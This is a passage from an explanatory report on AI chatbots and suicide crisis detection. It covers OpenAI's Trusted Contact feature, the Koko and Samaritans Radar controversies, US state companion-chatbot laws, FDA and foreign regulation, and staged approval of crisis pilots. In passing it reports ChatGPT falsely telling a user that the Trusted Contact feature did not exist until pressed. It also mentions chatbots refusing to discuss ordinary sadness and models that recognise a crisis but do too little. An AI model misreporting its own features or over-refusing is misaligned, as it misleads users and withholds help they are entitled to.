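2. **Acceptance.** That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
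3. **Warning.** If OpenAI's software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. It also encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests how to start the conversation.
4. **Human review.** Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
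5. **Limited message.** If the reviewers think it is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asking them to check in. The message includes no chat details or transcripts.

The third step protects users because OpenAI commits not to carry out human review or notify the contact under this feature unless the user has been warned. But the warning does not ask for permission, and OpenAI does not describe any way to decline at that point, although users can remove their contact in the settings at any time. Nominating a contact also means accepting human review, and someone who wants human review without having their family notified has no way to arrange it.

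The short message protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little information, and they don't learn whether the user has a plan. The sample message tells them they are not responsible for keeping the person safe and advises calling emergency services if they fear immediate danger. Contacts can also withdraw, but according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a request to its support team may take up to a week to take effect, so they could still receive an alert during that time.

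Users might not realize that the feature isn't available in ChatGPT's business or education workspaces. It's also unclear whether it covers people who injure themselves without wanting to die, because the launch announcement referred to self-harm but the help page refers only to suicide.

Some evidence supports involving a friend or relative. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose AI more often suggested contacting a friend, family member or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such link. People with supportive friends may be more likely to get or remember suggestions to contact them, so the survey justifies testing Trusted Contact but doesn't show that it works.

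### Why few users may have set it up

An advance-consent system protects only people who know about it. According to *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (NPR, 2026), the reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users she asked had never seen any mention of Trusted Contact. A colleague then created a new account in September, four months after the launch, and the sign-up process didn't mention the feature either. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT said it could not see such a feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

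OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and appears suicidal. That suggestion comes too late to be the main way people learn about the feature, because the user would have to pick someone while in distress, and that person would then have up to a week to accept. OpenAI also said adoption was good but gave no figures.

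Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before they have an emergency. In focus groups run by the non-profit Now Matters Now, people from peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had also said they wanted to choose someone in advance, while thinking clearly. People who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may need a contact most, but Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade them to choose one, since they often believe they are a burden to others.

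OpenAI built Trusted Contact on its alerts to parents, which give the user less control. An adult using Trusted Contact picks the recipient, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent or guardian. There are good reasons to treat minors differently. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue for respecting the choices of adults and older adolescents but accept stricter safeguards for younger children. However, a teenager whose parent is violent can't send the alert to an aunt instead, because Trusted Contact is only for adults. In outside tests, some alerts came late or not at all, so linking an account does not guarantee that a parent will hear about a crisis.

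### Koko's AI-assisted messages

Koko is a non-profit service where people share problems anonymously and other users reply. In October 2022 it let these volunteers draft replies with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, then edit, send or reject the drafts. The test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that people had rated the AI-assisted messages more highly, but that the approach failed once people learned a machine had helped write them.

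Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people seeking help. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the arrangement at sign-up and labelled each such message as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". However, Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the introduction to Koko's server on the chat platform Discord promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

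Even if Morris is right about the labels, they covered only the first kind of consent, to getting help from an AI, and not consent to taking part in an experiment. No ethics board reviewed the test. Morris said it was exempt from informed consent because he did not plan to publish the results. He also considered consent unnecessary because users had accepted the standard user agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. But not publishing an experiment doesn't make it safer for participants. Another reason not to rely on a user agreement is that most of Koko's users were adolescents, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

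The case against asking for consent was stronger in another experiment Koko had run that year. Koko randomly assigned young adults who appeared to be at risk to receive either a hotline number or a one-minute exercise that produced a safety plan. They had consented only to the privacy policy and terms of service. Morris argued that a further request at that moment would have driven many of them away from help. He may well be right about a long form, but it would have taken only a few seconds to read one sentence saying that Koko was comparing two kinds of help, with a button to skip the study and get both.

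### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans launched Radar on 29 October 2014. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted words that suggested distress. Samaritans did not notify the people whose tweets Radar scanned or ask for their consent. Critics warned that people would stop writing honestly about their mental health, and that bullies could use the alerts to find someone at a low point. Samaritans says it suspended Radar nine days after the launch and closed it permanently the following March.

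Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It said that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet, and that people would not reasonably expect their words to trigger one. It concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. It also cited press estimates that only 4% of the alerts were genuine.

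Samaritans had also argued that it was protecting people's "vital interests", a legal ground for using personal data when someone's life is at stake. But Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) points out that this ground applied only when a person could not consent or the organisation could not reasonably be expected to ask. Samaritans could have asked people whether they wanted friends to receive such alerts. Trusted Contact works roughly that way, since the person whose messages OpenAI scans decides who will hear about them, whereas Radar left that decision to the person who wanted to watch.

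### Acting without consent when danger is imminent

The strongest reason to override a refusal is that the person may also want to live. 988 Lifeline (2024) defends acting without consent as a last resort, partly by arguing that people are typically ambivalent about dying until the danger has passed or they have died. Acute periods can also be short, and someone who survives one can still object to what was done, while a death can't be reversed. Kaveladze and colleagues otherwise want chatbots to respect users' choices, but would have them recommend emergency care even to users who push back, which is still very different from sending the police.

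CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that about 1% of people who contact 988 receive an emergency response they did not agree to. A Pew Charitable Trusts survey cited in Crime and Justice News' *Calling 988 In Mental Health Crisis Rarely Prompts 'Emergency Rescue'* found that about one in five adults worry about police involvement if they call. Unwanted visits may therefore also discourage other people from asking for help.

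Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) describes harm from police responses and forced treatment, based on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a mental health crisis. Trans Lifeline is a support line that campaigns against such interventions, so its sample can't show how often they do harm. But 988 Lifeline itself acknowledges that a police response has questionable value for preventing suicide.

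It is hard to measure whether welfare checks save lives, because nobody would randomly withhold them from people in imminent danger. The best evidence is about involuntary hospitalisation, which can follow a check. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people evaluated for it, using differences between physicians to estimate its effect in cases where some would have hospitalised the person and others would not. Their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that hospitalisation in these cases raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. The researchers suggest lost earnings and housing as possible causes.

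These judgement calls made up about 43% of evaluations, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. The result is a reason for caution in uncertain cases, which make up most of a chatbot's alerts. It doesn't apply to cases where physicians would agree that someone needs to be in hospital, which presumably include the most obvious emergencies, or to visits that end with a conversation at the door.

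A crisis line counsellor can at least talk to the caller before deciding whether to send police. An automated alert on a general-purpose chatbot may be right only 12% of the time, which is too seldom to justify such a drastic step, so an operator should never send police on an alert alone. A trained person should first assess the danger and try to reach the user and anyone they have nominated, as Sona's clinician did before the pilot's only welfare check. The operator should also tell users at sign-up that it may send police to check on them.

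### When detection duties meet health-privacy law

Operators can also face conflicting legal demands. Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. To comply, an operator has to infer users' mental states from what they write. Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, points out that under privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut, a label such as "possible suicidal ideation" can count as protected health data even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis and the label is wrong.

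Privacy law favours data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more than the purpose requires. But a system needs a record of earlier conversations to notice a user's gradual decline. Operators also need to keep some conversations to find out which crises their detector missed.

If people who use AI for mental health support refuse or withdraw consent, developers may also have to train their detectors without data from the people most at risk. Hanson gives the example of a Vermont measure, H 814, which requires companies to get revocable consent before they collect or share sensitive data. Removing names from the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining context may allow someone to work out who wrote a message, and removing every identifying detail can also remove context that the detector needs.

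The conflict is smaller if operators treat the six kinds of consent separately. Checking a message for danger as it arrives doesn't require using it to train a model later. A user could therefore refuse training and research and still be protected by the detector, and the operator could delete most of the detector's results after a short period. The operator could then ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for safety audits, as Slingshot did with Ash.

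Separating the permissions does not help when a user objects to the scanning itself. If the law requires both detection and consent, the operator can't turn off scanning for that user or continue it without their consent. It may have to stop serving the user, who could then turn to a chatbot that doesn't look for signs of a crisis.

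## What laws and regulators require

Most of the laws that require operators to look for signs of suicide are recent American state laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count 12 of them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force as of December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring users to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. They differ on which chatbots they cover, how good the detection must be and who can sue.

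### What California's SB 243 requires

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It places its duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. A charity or university can therefore be an operator even if another company built the chatbot.

This law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, video game bots that can't discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how its maker describes it. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this may cover multipurpose tools. ChatGPT probably qualifies,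 since it can remember earlier conversations and many people confide in it.

The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. Read literally, this wording could discourage operators from letting a chatbot discuss suicide at all, although clinicians want it to ask about suicidal thoughts. Oregon's law avoids this problem by targeting content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

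It is also unclear whether an operator breaks the law by missing a single crisis. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol, so an operator could argue that it complied even though its detector failed to flag someone.

An operator must disclose that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These additional duties depend on actual knowledge, so they don't apply to an operator that never learns its users' ages.

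From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. The office will publish the data. A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety, however. The hypothetical detector described earlier, with a million weekly users and a sensitivity of 95%, raised 11,410 alerts. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 750 people a week instead of 75. But most of the alerts were false, so their number would fall by only 6%, and the state could not tell from the count that the detector had broken.

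Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits, but Assembly amendments removed that requirement (California Legislature, 2025).

### Adam's Law

California brought audits back in a second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

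GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the duties in full. Most of them start on 1 July 2027 and concern users under 18. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, they must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory limit exempts information necessary for the child's safety, so an operator can still track a gradual decline.

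When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text requires it to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a linked parent (unless that could put the child in serious danger), or do both. This is less strict than Lecher's report that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A teenager with a violent father, for example, could get help without an alert going home. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

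Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm. The first independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most makers of purpose-built chatbots. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive, and another group objected to the cost for startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

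Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties to known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and nothing in the text delays the deletion, so for six months in 2027 neither law appears to require break reminders for children. The crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

### How other states differ

The table in Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares five state laws. It dates the earliest, New York's, to November 2025.

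| Law | Applies from | What the operator must do in a crisis | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | "Reasonable efforts" |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Refer the user to crisis services | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Refer the user to the 988 line, and intervene further if the suicidal statements continue | "Evidence-based methods" for detection, "clinical best practices" for the further step |
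| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Refer the user to crisis services, including for eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 2027 | Respond to suicidal ideation or self-harm | "Clinical best practices and expertise" |

Oregon has the narrowest definition of a companion in this group. It covers only chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A general-purpose chatbot that seldom raises feelings unprompted might fall outside it, even if many distressed people use it. Washington's definition is nearly as broad as California's, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that it could cover ordinary brand chatbots. Companies lobby over these definitions. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying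 to write the rules to exempt some of their main products.

Connecticut is unusually strict about minors. Tobey and colleagues explain that an operator may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, or of offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Almost any language model can give a harmful reply if someone tries to provoke one, so a court that took "capable of" literally could bar most companion chatbots from serving minors in the state.

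Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It bans about a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can sue, and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Gluck told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could make the law harder to enforce.

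In most states only the attorney general can enforce these laws, but Hanson notes that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. States can also sue under general consumer protection law, as eight did against OpenAI in October.

Another group of laws restricts AI that offers therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law covers companies that offer or advertise therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot can probably hold much the same conversation if its maker doesn't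 call it therapy. The ban on detecting mental states, read literally, might stop a clinic from using a crisis detector like Cerebral's.

### Whether federal action changes the state laws

The federal government has not yet overridden state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that aimed to do so, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Neither the framework nor the warning invalidates state laws, which stand unless Congress overrides them by statute or a court strikes them down. In late October Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

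States have meanwhile continued to introduce chatbot bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 in 37 states this year. Operators should therefore prepare for the January deadlines rather than wait for the federal government to remove them.

### The dispute over "evidence-based methods"

Legislators wanted these laws mainly because almost nothing else governed companion chatbots. According to an analysis of an earlier version of SB 243 for the California Legislature, there were few meaningful safeguards and the bill would fill a regulatory gap. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 and co-wrote Adam's Law, argued in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* that California had to act because the federal government would not. Without a requirement for evidence, an operator could write a short list of keywords, never test it and call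 it a protocol.

Hanson objects that companies can't tell what would satisfy the requirement. The laws define neither "evidence-based methods" nor "suicidal ideation". Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method, outside strict clinical settings, for predicting whether someone will harm themselves or attempt suicide. Language models also handle passive ideation inconsistently. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

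Research on health records does show that predictions of suicide are very inaccurate, but the laws don't require them, so part of this objection doesn't apply. California's law concerns measuring suicidal ideation, and Oregon's concerns detecting ideation or intent in what the user writes. Detectors can detect this fairly well when people are explicit, and a deployer can produce evidence of how well. "Measuring" fits a questionnaire like the one in the Sona pilot better than a classifier, though legislators are unlikely to have wanted every user to fill in a form.

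The rest of the objection is sound, because the laws don't specify how much evidence is enough. Verily's filter did much better on one set of messages than on another, so a company could truthfully cite its best test result even if its users' messages are more like the set on which its filter did worst. The alternatives, "reasonable methods" and "clinical best practices", are no clearer, because they also leave the decision to a regulator or court, possibly after someone has died. A more useful rule would require operators to test their detector on a sample of their own users' conversations and publish the miss rate with its margin of error.

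Hanson also found that none of the companion chatbot laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Adam's Law, which came later, doesn't set one either. Its time limits apply to every child regardless of risk, and a credible threat triggers a notification or a connection to a crisis line, not an end to the chat. Cutting off someone in crisis can do harm, and legislators have no evidence from which to choose a fixed cut-off, though companies may find the lack of one inconvenient.

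### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, the requirements for a chatbot depend mainly on its intended use. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that software is a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease. The same language model could therefore be a device when one company offers it as a treatment for depression and a wellness product when another offers it for relaxation.

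A disclaimer does not settle whether an app is a medical device, because the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) can infer the intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An app that calls itself a wellness coach but takes users through a course of treatment for panic disorder could still be a device. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises.

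Device status imposes duties that the state laws don't. Manufacturers must report certain adverse events, and riskier products need the FDA's authorisation before they go on sale. The agency usually expects a randomised trial in which the comparison group gets a sham or another active product, because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo. The Therabot trial used a waiting list, which is a weak comparison by that standard. A company can also submit a plan for future changes, so that it doesn't need a new application for each update the plan covers.

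These rules put the heaviest burden on companies that claim to treat people, as Woebot's makers found. They place few requirements on general-purpose chatbots, which far more people in distress use.

### What the FDA has done since November 2025

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. On 6 November its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI for psychiatric conditions. The agency wanted advice on what evidence to require before and after a product goes on sale, and on how the risks change when no clinician supervises the chatbot. Mondaq reported that experts at the meeting called for a distinction between products that people buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and oversees. They also wanted a clearer boundary between these products and wellness products. The committee only advises the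 FDA, so the meeting changed no rules.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten (2026) explains that requirements would depend on how clinically significant the device's task is and how independently the device acts. An autonomous therapy chatbot would presumably rank high on both. The FDA also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After release, manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying general model as well as their own version of it. This would help the many deployers whose chatbots depend on a model that another company can change.

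The paper is not policy or guidance, according to MedTech Dive. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments before the comment period closed on 19 October. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026), a brief news summary, describes a pilot under which some medical AI could reach patients first and be proven safe later. This would make monitoring after release much more important.

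*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from a company with its own app, reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 29 September, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators in California to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Few if any generative therapy chatbots are likely to meet that exception unless the FDA's position changes before then.

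### Utah, Britain, the European Union and China

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign time-limited agreements with companies to try out unproven AI products. The company accepts conditions and oversight, and in return the state may reduce fines or give it time to fix a violation before fining it. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers in schools. Such agreements let a state learn from a pilot before it writes permanent rules, but reduced penalties don't make the chatbot safer, so the conditions have to. Since May 2025 a separate Utah law has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricted the sale of users' data. It also gives companies a legal defence if they file and follow a written safety policy.

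Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health technologies in February 2025. Like the FDA, the MHRA considers a product's purpose, but it also considers how much the software does. A product that diagnoses or treats a condition and adapts its output to the user is likely to be a medical device, while a digital version of a self-help leaflet is not. The guidance interprets existing device law and does not add a duty for general-purpose chatbots to detect crises.

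The EU's AI Act doesn't expressly require crisis detection either. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A mental illness may count as a disability, but acute distress alone is not listed. A duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, was due to apply from August 2026. The Act also classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

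In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the most demanding crisis rule, in draft measures on AI that imitates human personality. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would go beyond Trusted Contact, where users decide whether to name anyone. It would also be very expensive. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a service with 100 million weekly users would need staff to take over conversations with about 150,000 people a week, not counting false alerts. China revised its 2023 rules on generative AI considerably between draft and adoption, so an operator there should follow the adopted text, not the draft.

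### What the rules leave to the operator

None of the five state laws in the table limits the share of crises a detector may miss. One operator's detector could miss one crisis in 20 and another's could miss one in three, yet both operators could publish identical protocols and say they use evidence-based methods. The difference might have legal consequences only after someone was hurt and filed a lawsuit.

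State laws also set few requirements for staffing. Washington's law allows automated or human responses, and California's and Oregon's don't require anyone to read an alert. A banner with a telephone number may therefore be enough to comply, although few people in the available studies reported calling a helpline after a chatbot suggested it. Oregon's law comes closest to requiring more. Operators there must provide "additional intervention" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't define the term, which could mean a trained counsellor or a more strongly worded message.

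The laws also set almost no conditions for suspending a service. An operator without a protocol may not run a companion chatbot in these states, and New York's new law could lead to a shutdown after a lawsuit. But neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires an operator to pause after a certain number of missed crises, when its reviewers fall behind, or when a model update makes replies worse. Adam's Law does require a new risk assessment before a substantial modification. That might have caught a change like Tessa's if minors were using the chatbot, but the requirement applies before release, not once harm has begun. Voluntary readiness frameworks cover some of these points, but an operator that wants a firm limit has to write its own and give someone the authority to enforce it.

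## Evidence and controls needed before a pilot starts

An operator can set its own limits by approving a chatbot in stages and letting more people use it only after someone has accepted the evidence so far. The six approval gates in the table combine parts of several published frameworks. Job titles will differ between a hospital and a small charity, but nobody should approve their own work.

| Gate | Evidence the operator needs | Who signs |
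|---|---|---|
| Define users and excluded uses | A written purpose, an estimate of how many users will be at risk, and what help they would otherwise have | Head of the service and a senior clinician |
| Analyse hazards | A log of what could go wrong, with a control and a responsible person for each entry | Clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for managing the product's risks |
| Test offline | Results for the finished product on conversations that are new to its developers | Clinical safety officer, after someone outside the development team has run the tests |
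| Run the detector silently | Missed crises, false alerts and the number of alerts on an existing service | Clinical safety officer and head of the crisis team |
| Open to a small supervised group | A rehearsed handover, staff for all opening hours and valid consent | Heads of the service and the crisis team, plus an ethics committee if it is research |
| Widen | Incidents, missed crises and contact rates in the small group, and proof that staffing can grow | A panel with no stake in the product |

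### From a written purpose to a wider launch

Suppose a university wants to offer a chatbot to 400 students waiting for counselling. It first writes down what the chatbot is for, such as help with sleep and exam stress, and what it is not for, such as treating psychosis. A student in psychosis may still log in, so the university also has to decide what the service will do for each kind of user it excludes. The counselling team can estimate how many students on the list have suicidal thoughts. The university needs this estimate to plan staffing and the size of every later test.

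A hazard is anything that could lead to harm. One entry in the hazard log might be that a student mentions suicide at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and nobody reads the alert. The university could close the chat overnight or pay for a night team, then send test alerts at random hours to check that the control works. The six crisis categories Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team defined are a reasonable starting point, but they leave out psychosis and eating disorders. They also describe only the user's state, while some of the worst hazards come from the organisation, such as a supplier changing the model without telling anyone.

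The offline test should cover the chatbot's instructions, memory and classifiers as well as the model. Someone outside the development team should choose the conversations and set the pass marks before seeing any results. The conversations should include hints of a crisis, long chats and local slang. They should also include harmless messages, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss ordinary sadness has failed too. Recognising a crisis and acting on it should be scored separately, since models often recognise a crisis but then do too little.

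Passing a safety test can be weak evidence of safety if the test has few scenarios. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) proposes a test for chatbots that support family carers. A model passes if it scores at least 70% and has no automatic failures, such as missing a crisis or giving medical advice. The automatic failures are a good idea because they prevent a warm manner from making up for a missed crisis. But the test has only 17 scenarios. Even if all of them contained a crisis, a model that missed none could still have a true miss rate of 16%.

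In a silent run, the detector processes messages from an existing service, such as the counselling team's text line, but its alerts change nothing for the user. Staff handle every message as usual, and the operator compares their judgement with the alerts. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* requires local evidence before moving to a higher level of deployment, including sensitivity, specificity, calibration and whether staff follow the escalation procedure. A clinician still has to read the silent alerts promptly, because it would be wrong to record that someone is in danger and do nothing. Students may also write differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot, so a small supervised group is still needed after a good silent run.

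The size of that group should depend on how many alerts the staff can handle. At the rate in Sona's second phase, all 400 students would produce about 175 alerts in the first month, and 50 students would produce about 22. With only 50 students, staff can also read every conversation and catch crises the detector misses. They can't do this once the service grows, so the panel that approves expansion needs to know how many crises only the staff found.

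### How the main frameworks differ

None of the main frameworks covers all of this, so an operator will probably need more than one. READI, short for Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation, covers the widest range of evidence. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, explain its six criteria:

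- Safety: the chatbot prevents dangerous behaviour and does not behave in extreme ways itself.
- Privacy: it does not disclose health information without permission, and people can see their own.
- Equity: it works equally well for different groups and respects their cultures.
- Engagement: people use it as much as they need to, neither too little nor too much.
- Effectiveness: it reduces symptoms and improves people's lives.
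- Implementation: it fits into clinical work at a reasonable cost.

Stade and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for depression that monitors for suicidal thoughts and protects health data, but has no evidence that it works better than no treatment. Its users also spend so much time on it each day that it may be too engaging. An operator that had tested only the crisis detector would have approved this product. Stade and colleagues recommend applying the criteria before a large launch and repeatedly afterwards, but their brief doesn't set pass marks or specify who should decide.

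England's health service assigns responsibility for clinical safety through DCB0129, its standard for makers of health software, which appears in NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer has to appoint a clinical safety officer, who may run hazard workshops, oversee the hazard log and judge whether each risk is low enough to accept. This work leads to a clinical safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers organisations that deploy the software.

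The manufacturer must also share its safety case report with the deploying organisation. According to NHS guidance, ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to disclose only the risks that remain. With a full report, a charity in NEDA's position could have checked whether the evidence for Tessa covered generated replies or only prewritten ones.

DCB0129 took effect in July 2018 and covers mental health services, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that people use privately at home. It also sets no maximum miss rate for crisis detection. NHS England is reviewing the standard, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

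Other proposals classify chatbots by level and attach restrictions to each. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, by the clinician Brenner, adapts this idea and proposes six levels. Level 1 covers general-purpose AI with no mental health function and has no mental health restrictions. Level 3 covers apps for supportive conversation, which require human oversight and may not be used with severely ill patients. Level 5 covers AI that gives personal therapeutic guidance, which must share the care with a human professional. Level 6 systems may operate only in research.

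It makes sense for safeguards to increase with what a product does. But Brenner's scheme could put general-purpose chatbots at the level with no restrictions because their makers did not design them for mental health, and most distressed people who use a chatbot use a general-purpose one. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* avoids this problem by classifying uses instead of products. Its highest tier covers crisis intervention, severe illness and unsupervised use by minors, and requires a human in the loop throughout. Brenner calls the scheme's levels preliminary, and nobody has yet tested the review's tiers in practice.

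Partnership on AI's 2026 primer is mainly about the large companies behind general-purpose chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz separate model training, product design and company policy because each offers different ways to prevent harm. They wrote the primer for a workshop attended by more than 50 people. Participants called for shared benchmarks and broadly agreed that companies should not just measure their own systems against their own standards. They considered the warm handoff to a person a largely unsolved problem. The primer focuses on English and the United States, and it does not include a test for operators to pass.

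Partnership on AI's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* promised three to five best practices with detailed guidance, and a standing advisory group. Its later *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts companies' current responses into six types but does not set a standard for them, and concludes that the infrastructure for coordinated action does not yet exist. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* says that an association taskforce also plans to develop guidance, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. Until shared standards arrive, operators have to choose and defend their own pass marks.

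### What ethics approval does not settle

An ethics committee decides whether a study treats its participants acceptably, including whether they can give valid consent and whether the risks are reasonable given what researchers may learn. The committee doesn't usually test the software, and its approval doesn't cover a later public launch.

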